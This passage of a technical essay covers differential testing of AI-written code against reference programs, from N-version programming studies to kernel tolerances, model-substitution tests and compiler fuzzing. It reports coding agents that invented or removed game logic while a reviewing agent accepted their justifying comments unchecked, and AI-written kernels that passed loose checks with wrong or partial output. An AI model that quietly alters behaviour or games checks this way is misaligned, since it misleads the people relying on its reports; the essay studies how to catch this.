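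Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson had counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. He argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Their reply is fair for an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's distinction is the right one for testing, because if the reference and the replacement give different wrong answers, the harness reports a divergence and somebody investigates.

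A larger experiment supported Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), Eckhardt and colleagues analysed twenty versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers at four universities had built and certified. According to Knight and Leveson, the group included Kelly and also rejected the assumption of independent failures.

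Les Hatton accepted in 1997 that failures were dependent but argued that several versions were still worth having. He claimed that, for the same money, three programs of ordinary quality that vote would be more reliable than one excellent program. Knight and Leveson's data partly supports him. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculate that a vote among three of the student programs fails about a nineteenth as often as a single program.

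Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as the programs improved, but Littlewood and colleagues disagree. They imitated better programming by removing the worst student programs one at a time. The advantage first fell from 19 to 7, then rose unevenly to 92. When researchers simulated sensor failures in the twenty aerospace programs, voting helped less in the condition where a single program was most reliable. It cut failures by a factor of only 2.1 there, compared with 64 in a condition where programs failed about 170 times as often. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance whether failures will become more or less dependent.

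The same uncertainty affects a comparison with a reference. The missed share may be much higher for the finished replacement than a tester measured on an early, unreliable draft, because the remaining faults may mostly affect the hard inputs.

### Programs written by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models in total, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. They then ran these programs on a million random inputs, using a new Python program as the reference and the same definition of failure.

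The agents' programs were more reliable than the students', and 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent, a difference of 29.2 standard deviations.

Most of these failures came from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To decide this, a program needs the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many agents instead computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the circumcircle is much too big. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program that uses the circumcircle will therefore wrongly reject a circle of radius 6 as too small.

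The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the tools. Ron and colleagues looked at the 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language or the tool was not enough to make the programs fail differently.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failing on an input if at least two of its members failed. Mean failures fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

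A simple pattern of overlapping failures reproduces these voting results exactly. In it, 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and two programs fail together on another ten. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, 419 inputs in a million therefore have a difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375, and a random pair of programs fails together on about 57 inputs per million. Dividing by the mean of 387 gives an upper limit of about 15% on the missed share, eight times the figure for the students.

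| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs that defeated two or more programs | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Share of one program's failures that another also had | 1.8% | 15% |
| Mean failures of a three-program vote, per million | 37 | 131 |

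Three agents' programs voting together failed more often than three students' programs, although the agents' programs were individually better, because the agents' shared failures involved many more programs at once. The agents look better if we compare only observed and expected coincidences, since they had 3.7 times as many as expected and the students had 10 times as many. In both experiments, a single bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the share would be below 4% for the students and about 30% for the agents.

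The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different reference programs and different random inputs. Both also covered only one specification, and one common mistake accounts for nearly all of the agents' result. No OpenAI Codex program that passed the entry tests failed on any input, so better models may avoid this mistake. That would reduce the number of failures, but it wouldn't show that the remaining ones are independent.

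Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They asked twelve models to solve 224 competitive-programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They took five samples of each combination and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, about 30 on average.

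Nogueira and colleagues measured how much voting improved on the average single program, as a fraction of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. The fraction was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so adding programs hardly helped. The proportion of correct results rose only from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five.

The choice of model mattered most. When all three programs came from the same model, voting achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 for a mixture of models. Using one language instead of several reduced the share to 0.37, and prompt style made almost no difference. The best pairing of models, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 in groups of three. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. Nogueira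 and colleagues didn't test the largest frontier models, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

They also read about 650 partly correct programs to see what had gone wrong. On one problem, most of the 34 failed programs had the same underlying fault, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They used only overall properties of a grid, such as its dimensions, when the answer depended on the positions of the values. On another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they used a slow method where a direct formula exists, and four models wrote 209 of those programs.

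These results matter most to a tester who asks an AI to write both the replacement and the reference. Using two models is better than using one, but Ron and colleagues' results show that a different model, tool and language can still produce the same mistake. Using a different method gives better protection. For the circle problem, a slow reference could search numerically for the centre whose greatest distance to the three points is smallest. This search follows the definition directly, so it has no step where the two circles could be confused.

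### From voting to comparison

Voting experiments tend to make shared failures look more harmful than they are for testing against a reference. A vote among three programs hides an error in one of them, but it fails when two are wrong, even if they are wrong in different ways. Comparing a replacement with its reference exposes an error in either one, and it still works when both are wrong in different ways because their outputs don't match.

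When both programs are wrong, the chance that a comparison misses the error depends on how many outputs are possible. If the output is yes or no, there is only one wrong answer, so two wrong programs always agree. McAllister, Tai and Vouk (1987) make this point about voting in *Experiments in Fault Tolerant Software Reliability*, and it applies equally to a comparison. If there are r possible outputs and every wrong one is equally likely, two unrelated errors match with probability 1/(r − 1), which is one in 255 for an 8-bit number, but related errors match far more often.

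Comparing intermediate results can therefore reduce the missed share. In the launch program, two versions that are wrong about different conditions may reach the same wrong launch decision, but their lists of 241 values will differ. If both versions get the same condition wrong, the comparison misses that error, because a condition can only be true or false and so their wrong values match. The agents that computed the circumcircle almost certainly gave the same wrong answers on the inputs where they failed together.

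Researchers in the 1980s studied two-program testing in its own right, under the names *back-to-back testing* and *comparison testing*. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, give a formula for its power. Let P₊ be the probability that at least one program fails on a random input, and let γ be the probability that all the answers still match when that happens. One test then reveals a failure with probability:

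P_D = (1 − γ)P₊

To see at least one failure with confidence α, the tester needs this many random inputs:

T = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − P_D)

Suppose a replacement fails on one input in 1,000, and the reference fails only on inputs where the replacement fails too. Then γ equals the missed share. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4,600 inputs if the missed share is zero, 5,400 if it is 15% and 46,000 if it is 90%. As long as the missed share is below 100%, a higher share only adds computing time. McAllister and colleagues likewise found that back-to-back testing can sometimes help even when failures are strongly correlated.

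This reasoning applies to individual faults as well as to whole programs. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reports that the coincident failures in the student programs at first made comparison testing look dangerous, but that a closer look at the faults was more encouraging. Two faults rarely caused failures on exactly the same inputs with the same results. Much more often, they caused failures together on some inputs and separately on others. Brilliant, Knight and Ammann published further work on comparison testing in *On the performance of software testing using multiple versions* (1990).

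When the failures of the reference and the replacement overlap only partly, testing can still find the fault, because one disagreement is enough to reveal it. Suppose a fault causes 1,000 failures per million inputs and the reference gives the same wrong answer on 900 of them. Testing misses 90% of the failures, but the other 100 will lead an engineer to the fault, and correcting it removes all 1,000. If the reference gives the same wrong answer on all 1,000, no number of tests will reveal the fault. Partial overlap was normal for the students' faults, but exact matches were common among the agents' programs.

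Correcting the visible faults also raises the missed share. If a replacement has 900 failures per million from faults that sometimes cause a divergence and 100 from faults that never do, the missed share starts at 10% or a little more. Once engineers correct every visible fault, 100 failures remain and the missed share is 100%. The harness then reports no divergences, whatever the starting share was.

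Back-to-back testing has had mixed results in experiments. Bishop reports that it found 31 of 33 faults in the reactor programs. It also exposed a fault that the final versions shared, which an incorrect acceptance test had caused. It found 18 of 27 faults in the launch programs, as many as more laborious methods did, and 123 of 270 in another experiment.

Bishop thinks the rules for investigating a disagreement explain part of the gap. In the reactor tests, any disagreement led the researchers to examine all three programs. In the other two experiments, a fault counted as found only if a correct majority outvoted the faulty program. If two programs shared a fault and the third was right, the third looked faulty. A tester who always believes the reference makes the same mistake and throws away evidence the comparison has already produced.

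### Writing from the specification or translating the code

An AI agent can either write a replacement from the specification or translate the reference's code. The experiments with students and agents all concern programs written from a specification. Translation is more common in the ports described earlier, and a translated program's failures overlap with the reference's differently.

A faithful translation copies the reference's faults along with everything else. For these inherited faults the missed share is 100%. The translator also makes new mistakes, such as dropping a check or using a number type that is too small. Vouk and McAllister expect errors of this kind to be random and unrelated to faults in the old program, so nearly all of them should appear as divergences. If inherited faults cause failures at rate h and new mistakes at rate n, and the two rarely affect the same input,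 then:

missed share ≈ h / (h + n)

Suppose the old system fails on 100 inputs per million, and a translation keeps all those failures and adds 900 of its own. Comparing the two systems misses the 100 shared failures, so the missed share is 10%. After engineers correct all the new mistakes, the missed share rises to 100%, even though the translation is now exactly as good as the old system.

A port may only need to match the old system, as in McKeeman's example of replacing an old compiler. Vouk and McAllister argue that identical wrong answers matter less in porting, because the purpose is to check that the change has not broken anything. But comparing a translation with its source is nearly useless for finding out whether the old answers are right.

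A replacement written from the specification can expose the old system's faults. Suppose it fails on 1,000 inputs per million, including 20 of the 100 on which the old system fails. The replacement is right on the other 80, so the harness will report them as divergences. These are false alarms about the replacement, but they point to real faults in the old system. This approach takes more work, because the two programs will also differ wherever the specification allows a choice.

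Neither approach protects against a mistake in the specification. Bishop reports that in an early experiment with three reactor-shutdown programs, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the faults that came from the specification, which all three teams had used.

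With AI agents, the line between writing a program from the specification and working from the old code is less clear. If the reference's source code is public, the model may have seen it during training, and a program it writes from the specification alone may still repeat the reference's mistakes. An agent that can open the old code while it works may copy parts of it without being asked. A tester who wants an independent program should keep the old code out of the agent's workspace, and should treat agreement between the two programs as weaker evidence of correctness if the reference is a well-known open-source project.

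## Defining what counts as a difference

A harness needs a rule for deciding whether two outputs differ. A strict rule raises false alarms over harmless differences. Each time the tester loosens the rule, the harness raises fewer false alarms but also misses more real faults. The tester should choose the rule before the AI starts work, because without one it is easy to mistake visible progress for correctness.

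### Byte-for-byte identity

The strictest rule compares the programs themselves. In *matching decompilation*, a programmer reconstructs source code from a compiled program, and the reconstruction passes if the original compiler turns it into the same bytes. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this suits AI agents because they can repeat the check for hours without a person grading the work. A function that matches also doesn't need to be run on test inputs.

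Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes a project that began without such a rule. Three AI agents translated a first-person shooter into C++ and a fourth reviewed their work. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 from 2009. After a month the agents had covered about 80% of it. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read. But the agents had used wrong types and data layouts, invented some logic and removed other logic as unnecessary.

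The reviewing agent could look at the original game, but nobody had told it what "correct" meant. Heumann's team also wanted modern code that would run on other systems, so some departures from the original were acceptable. When a worker agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer accepted the comment instead of checking the original.

The team then postponed the modernisation and added an automatic check. According to CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026), the check compiled the reconstructed functions with the original tools and compared the bytes with the original's. References to other parts of the program only had to point to the same item, because their addresses change when code moves. Tom's Hardware reports that by October 2026, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte.

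The remaining 16% may or may not be wrong, since a function can fail to match just because the compiler kept a value in a different register. A function that does match can still misbehave if it calls a faulty one. Byte identity is also useless for a port from C to Rust, or for a kernel that is faster because it works differently, so in these cases the tester has to compare behaviour.

### More than the returned value

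A function that withdraws money from an account can return the right balance but fail to save it. CodeReport Global recommends giving both systems identical copies of the starting state, then comparing everything that matters afterwards, including changed data, files written, network requests and errors.

Testers must decide how closely memory behavior has to match. One programmer cited by CodeReport Global runs the original and reconstructed functions in a simulator and compares every memory access. This can catch a stray write that doesn't affect the return value, but it would reject a faster replacement that reads the same data in a different order. For most replacements, it makes more sense to compare the final contents of any memory that other code can see, and to limit how much memory the replacement can use.

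Running time also needs a limit, because it varies from run to run. Heumann's agents replaced direct reads of the game's settings with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. All of these lookups could have passed a test that compared only returned values.

Timing is easy to mismeasure. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, timed AI-written kernels over 100 trials after five warm-up runs. Three apparent speed-ups disappeared when they repeated the measurement in a clean process. They also wrongly withdrew a real speed-up because their timing loop paused between trials, which let the GPU slow down.

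### Behaviour the specification leaves open

Two correct programs can differ wherever the specification allows a choice. For example, the C standard places no requirements on a program once a signed integer overflows, a case of *undefined behaviour*. The standard therefore allows a compiler to simplify the test x + 1 > x to "true", which is right whenever x + 1 doesn't overflow. It also allows a compiler to perform the addition, wrap round to a negative number and give "false" for the largest x.

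The simplest response is to exclude such inputs, either by never generating them or by running the program with extra checks that stop it when undefined behaviour occurs. The harness should count the inputs it excludes. If it excludes 30% of them, agreement on the other 70% is not evidence of agreement on the excluded ones.

The harness can remove other differences by *normalisation*, which means converting both outputs to a standard form before comparing them. If a program may return records in any order, the harness can sort both lists. But if the specification requires customers in order of surname, and only those with the same surname may appear in any order, sorting the whole list would hide a replacement's failure to order by surname. The harness should check the surname order first, then sort only within each surname.

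Timestamps present the same choice. Blanking them out removes the false alarms but also hides time zone errors in the replacement. Giving both systems the same artificial clock avoids the problem, because their timestamps must then match. CodeReport Global likewise recommends freezing the clock where possible and normalising only fields that don't matter. Users may still depend on a field that the specification doesn't mention.

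### Rounding and tolerances

Computers usually store fractional numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, the common 32-bit format can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result that rounds back to 16,777,216, so doing it twice changes nothing. Adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 16,777,218.

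Optimised code routinely changes this order because a GPU splits a long sum among many threads. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAO* that kernels also merge operations, and that even the same GPU can give slightly different results on two runs. Many fast kernels use less precise numbers too. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the next number it can represent after 256 is 258. A rule that required identical bits would reject most optimised kernels, including some that are more accurate than the reference.

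The usual test therefore allows a *tolerance*, the largest numerical difference that still counts as agreement:

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|

Here x is the replacement's number and y is the reference's. The relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger errors in larger numbers. The absolute tolerance, atol, is needed because the relative part shrinks to zero as y does. With both set to 0.0001, an answer near 10,000 can be wrong by about 1, and an answer near 1 by about 0.0002. The reference should always supply y, because otherwise the tolerance would depend on the replacement's own answer.

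The test fails when all the correct answers are small. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for AI-written kernels, sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. One of its problems is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so the average correct answer is about 0.0000025. Agarwal and colleagues found that the largest was 0.00000402. If a kernel returns nothing but zeros, the test on that largest entry is:

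|0 − 0.00000402| = 0.00000402 ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.00000402

The output of zeros passes the check because the tolerance is about 25 times the largest correct answer. At the 16-bit setting, zeros pass on four of the 60 problems that Agarwal and colleagues examined.

Two kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own results had benefited from this. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Each entry was about 0.001, well below the tolerance of 0.01. They considered this kernel their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output. They investigated it because its measured 283-fold speed-up was physically impossible.

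Agarwal and colleagues now divide the error by the size of the correct output and require both of the following:

‖x − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02

max|x − y| / max|y| < 0.05

In these formulas, x and y are whole arrays, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An array of zeros scores 1 on both and fails. But both formulas can miss errors in small entries. If the correct output has one entry of 1,000 and 99 entries of 1, a kernel that gets the large entry right and writes zeros everywhere else scores about 0.01 and 0.001, and passes. Agarwal and colleagues also compare how much of each output is non-zero, which would catch this kernel, and check known properties such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

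Dividing each error by its own correct value isn't a safe alternative, because some correct values are almost zero. When Agarwal and colleagues used a minimum divisor of 10⁻¹², three correct kernels appeared wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

A tester can check for the zero problem before any replacement exists by submitting an array of zeros to the harness. If the zeros pass, either the tolerance is too large or the test inputs produce outputs that are too small. Agarwal and colleagues nearly repeated the mistake in their own benchmark, where one problem's largest output was only 1.25 times the tolerance. They fixed it by rescaling the starting data.

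### Calibrating a tolerance from measured error

A tester can choose a tolerance by measuring the rounding error in the calculation. This involves running trusted implementations on several kinds of hardware with the same inputs, then setting the tolerance just above nearly all the differences observed. A round number such as 0.0001 has no particular connection to the rounding error in a given calculation.

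Yao and colleagues did this separately for each operation in four neural networks, using four types of GPU. They also calculated the largest errors that the rules of computer arithmetic allow. For language models and similar networks, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than those limits. Long sums illustrate roughly why the gap can be so large. The worst possible rounding error in a sum of n numbers grows in proportion to n, but errors in random directions mostly cancel, so the typical error grows more like √n. For 10,000 numbers, that is a difference of about 100 times.

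The tighter tolerances made it harder to hide deliberate tampering. Yao and colleagues searched for small changes to a network's internal values that would alter its answer without exceeding the tolerance. Up to 2.4% of these attempts succeeded on the language model Qwen3-8B with the worst-case tolerances, but none did with the measured tolerances, which also caused no false alarms.

The tolerance must be set without using the replacement's output, or the replacement's faults could widen it. If a 64-bit version of the calculation is available, it can serve as the standard for both programs. The tester measures how far the old 32-bit kernel's output is from the 64-bit answer and allows the new kernel, say, twice that error.

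A looser rule is to compare the results people use, such as predicted labels, rather than the raw numbers behind them. In *OODTE*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, a tool that rewrites neural networks to make them more efficient. They compared the outputs of 130 networks with those of their rewritten versions, using the order of predicted labels for image classifiers, the overlap between boxes for object detectors, and shared word sequences for generated text. They found differences in 34 networks.

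Measures that compare label order or word overlap ignore rounding differences, but they also ignore changes that may matter. A classifier can become much less confident without changing the order of its labels, and "the dose is safe" shares most of its words with "the dose is not safe".

### The consistent comparison problem

A tolerance on the output may not work if a program compares a number with a threshold, because a small difference in the number can become a large difference in the output. Suppose a controller opens a valve at 100 degrees. One version calculates 99.99999 and keeps the valve shut, while another calculates 100.00001 and opens it. Both calculations are accurate to one part in ten million, but the programs take different branches and may produce completely different outputs.

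Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that programs that compare finite-precision results with a threshold can't guarantee consistent answers. Rounding first only moves the boundary, because 99.49999 degrees rounds to 99 and 99.50001 rounds to 100. Any rule that turns a number into a yes or no must change its answer somewhere, and two nearly equal numbers can fall on opposite sides of that point.

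This is rare in a program with one threshold. If temperatures are spread evenly over 100 degrees and the two versions differ by 0.00002, they will disagree on about one input in five million. A language model makes a similar choice for every *token*, a word or piece of a word, and each choice affects the rest of the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model always chose the highest-scoring token, yet produced 80 different outputs over 1,000 runs on the same input.

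To handle rounding differences near a threshold, the harness can record the number behind each decision. If both numbers are within the calibrated tolerance of the threshold, the harness can force the reference to take the replacement's branch and compare the results from there. Ignoring every input near the threshold would be easier, but it would hide the error in a replacement that opens a valve only above 100 degrees when the specification says "at 100 or above". An input of exactly 100 that needs no rounding should still produce the same decision in both systems.

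### Fixing or replaying random choices

Some programs use random numbers, which usually come from a generator whose entire sequence depends on a starting value, the *seed*. If both systems use the same generator, the same seed and the same order of draws, their outputs should match within the usual tolerance. The harness has to reset the seed before setting up each system. When Agarwal and colleagues forgot to do this, the reference and the replacement received different random weights, and three correct kernels appeared to have errors of 140%.

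A shared seed doesn't help if the replacement draws random numbers in a different order. The harness can instead record each random choice the reference makes and supply it to the replacement at the corresponding step. A tester can also treat a language model's whole reply as one such choice, recording it once and giving it to two versions of a service.

Karvonen and colleagues combine a shared seed with a tolerance to check whether a provider is running a language model correctly. The model gives each possible next token i a score ℓ[i]. The sampler adds random noise g[i], multiplied by a setting T called the *temperature*, and chooses the token with the highest total. Someone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. The checker feeds the provider's text into a trusted copy of the model and calculates, at each position:

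δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

Here v is the token the trusted copy would choose and c is the provider's token. If they are the same, δ is zero. If rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens was chosen, δ is tiny. A different model, or a badly compressed copy of the right one, tends to produce larger values.

Because the trusted copy follows the provider's text, one changed token doesn't make all the later ones count as different. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. If the rate were 98% and mismatches were independent, only about 13% of 100-token replies would match in full, so comparing whole replies would raise false alarms for most of them. Karvonen and colleagues combined the scores from 300 tokens and could distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly.

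### Comparing distributions

If the tester can't control the random choices, the remaining option is to compare the pattern of outputs over many runs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this method on companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, so Gao and colleagues could run the originals as references. They measured the distance between each service's outputs and the reference's:

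MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

MMD stands for *maximum mean discrepancy*. The outputs p and p′ come from the reference, q and q′ come from the service, and k measures how similar two outputs are. For k, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two texts had the same token. MMD is large when outputs from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble outputs from the other source.

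Suppose every answer is either "yes" or "no", and the reference answers "yes" 90% of the time and the service 80%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two service answers with probability 0.68, and a reference answer and a service answer with probability 0.74. The distance is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02.

Two samples from the same model will also differ by chance. Gao and colleagues therefore measured the distances between many pairs of samples from the reference, and flagged a service only if its distance from the reference was larger than about 95% of these. In simulations with an average of ten outputs for each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical altered model about three times in four (a median *power* of 77.4%). It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, and each test cost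 less than a dollar.

The measure of similarity determines which differences the test can detect. Suppose it counts the positions where two answers match. If the reference answers AA or BB equally often, and the service answers AB or BA equally often, two randomly drawn answers match in one position on average, whether they come from the same system or different ones. The measured distance between the systems is therefore zero, even though they never give the same answer.

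Many providers add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which change the text without changing the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Model Equality Testing gave false alarms in 67% of such cases, and a later test based on the ranks of tokens did so in 53%. Their method offers the model several equivalent tools, such as calendars from different companies, and compares how often it chooses each one. It gave false alarms in only 7% of cases and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. It could presumably miss a change that affects a model's writing but not its choice of tools.

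A looser tolerance can hide real differences. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, set the older tests' thresholds to accept a range of legitimate settings, including different temperatures and system prompts. This eliminated almost all false alarms, but the tests also lost almost all their ability to detect a provider that secretly sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, their power in the main comparison was zero.

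The new method in *API-TAIL* first adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies, then counts individual replies that still look unusual. It gave false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 settings, it detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. But with the provider's usual settings, it never detected 10% substitution by an earlier release of the same model from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

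Replacing the model on every request is easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that distinguished all 240 such substitutions among 16 models from honest service, using 250 requests each time. Other follow-up tests use narrower evidence. For example, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the distribution of one-token answers, and *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge.

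A test that assumes two systems are the same until the samples show otherwise has another weakness, because almost any replacement will pass if there are too few samples. An *equivalence test* reverses the assumption. The tester must choose the largest acceptable distance, and the replacement passes only if the samples are strong evidence that the true distance is smaller. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests for the distance that Gao and colleagues used.

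### Keeping the rule as narrow as possible

A single tolerance for every machine has to cover the noisiest one. When Karvonen and colleagues calibrated their method on two types of GPU together, the differences between the GPUs made it hard to detect a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for one model. Detection was much better when the provider and the checker used the same hardware. If the tester knows which type of machine produced an output, it makes sense to keep a separate tolerance for each type.

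The harness can also apply several rules to the same outputs. For example, it might reject a kernel only when an error exceeds the calibrated tolerance, but also record how many results match exactly. If a small edit leaves every result within the tolerance but reduces exact matches from 98% to 60%, the tester should find out why. Saving the outputs before any rounding or sorting lets the tester apply a stricter rule later without running both systems again.

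## Choosing inputs that expose differences

A rule for comparing outputs catches a fault only if some test input triggers it. The input has to make the program run the faulty code, the fault has to change a value, and the wrong value has to reach an output that the harness compares. For example, any pair of numbers runs the whole of the plain averaging formula, but only pairs with large sums make it overflow.

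Researchers have studied the choice of test inputs most closely for compilers. A compiler's input is a whole program, so the possible inputs vary enormously, and a fault often appears only when a program combines features in an unusual way.

### Random programs that are valid

Random bytes are nearly useless for testing a compiler, because it rejects them at the first line and the rest of its code never runs. McKeeman's generator produced C programs instead, but even a program that compiles without errors or warnings can have undefined behaviour, for which two correct compilers can give different results. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, so a generator that didn't avoid them would produce many false alarms.

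Csmith, which John Regehr's group at the University of Utah released in 2011, avoids them. It builds each program piece by piece, choosing at random from the constructs that C's grammar allows at that point and choosing again if the result would be unsafe. It keeps track of what each pointer may point to, so that the program never follows an invalid one. It also guards arithmetic, for example by replacing a / b with a call to a function that returns a if b is zero or the division would overflow. The finished program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from its global variables, so a wrong value in almost any of them changes the output.

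The harness compiles each program with several compilers, or with one compiler both with and without optimisation, and compares the checksums. A mismatch points to a *miscompilation*, in which a compiler silently produces a program that does something the C standard doesn't allow.

Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) describe three years of this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and miscompiled on valid programs. Most of the bugs were in code that optimises the program or generates machine code. Of 79 bugs in GCC, the GNU project's compiler, 49 were in the middle stage, where most optimisation happens, 17 were in the stage that generates machine code, and none were in the stage that reads the source. In LLVM, the other large open-source compiler, the corresponding figures were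 75, 74 and 10 out of 202. (The remaining bugs had no recorded location.)

An optimisation is valid only under certain conditions. If the programmer gets a condition slightly wrong, the mistake does no harm until a program hits a case the condition should have excluded. AI-written speed-ups consist largely of such shortcuts, so they are likely to have the same kind of fault.

CompCert, a C compiler whose central stages have a machine-checked proof of correctness, did much better than the others. Yang and colleagues found errors in parts the proof didn't cover, including the code that reads the source. But CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs they found in every other compiler. After about six processor-years of testing, they had found no miscompilation in the version then under development.

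Real programs rarely wrap each division in a function, as Csmith's guards do, and the optimiser may treat the wrapped version differently. YARPGen, a later tool from the same group, calculates the value of each variable as it writes the program, so it often doesn't need guards. It can also predict what the program should print, so it doesn't need a second compiler. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr reported in 2020 that YARPGen had found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler.

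### Changing code that never runs

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) describes how to turn one valid program into many tests. Two programs are *equivalent modulo inputs* if they give the same output on every input in a chosen set, even if they differ on other inputs.

The tester runs a program on one input and records which statements never run. For example, if the input sets n to 3, the line "if n > 10, divide total by d" never performs the division, so deleting the division cannot change the output for that input. The tester deletes a random selection of such statements, compiles the new version and runs it on the same input. If the output differs from the original program's, the compiler has made a mistake in one of the two versions.

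This works because n is only set to 3 when the program runs. The compiler therefore has to compile the division too, and the division affects how it arranges and optimises the code around it. Each deletion changes how the program is optimised without changing the correct answer. Le and colleagues reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, most of them miscompilations, and developers had fixed more than 100 by the time the paper appeared.

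The method compares a compiler with itself, so it also helps where an AI-written replacement accepts inputs that the reference can't handle. In a database, for instance, adding a condition that is true for every stored record should not change a query's result. A replacement that gives the same wrong answer both times would still pass.

### Testing Claude's compiler

Claude's C Compiler, or CCC, is a compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote in Rust, using GCC for comparison during debugging. According to a report on the project's GitHub page, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) wanted to know how wrong the compiler was, so he connected it to YARPGen in a loop. Each time CCC miscompiled a program, he used a tool to shrink the program to a few lines, then gave the result to OpenAI's coding agent Codex so it could fix the bug.

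After 11 fixes, YARPGen ran about 200,000 tests overnight without finding a miscompilation. Regehr then switched to Csmith, and another 200,000 or so tests also found nothing. The Csmith result is more informative because no Csmith program had guided the fixes. It suggests that Codex had repaired general faults instead of patching individual tests. However, the two generators overlap heavily, since both generate a lot of integer arithmetic.

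One of the shrunken programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The first number is stored as an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can't be negative. It is larger than 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, so reading the same 32 bits as a signed number gives −937,475,291. One fault that Codex fixed was a rule that treated many unsigned values as if they fitted the signed range. According to Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 faults involved integers of different sizes or signs.

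Random numbers expose faults like these better than hand-picked ones, because about half of all 32-bit numbers are above the signed limit. People who write tests by hand tend to choose numbers such as 3 or 100, which have the same value whether signed or unsigned, so their tests could run the faulty code many times without producing a wrong result.

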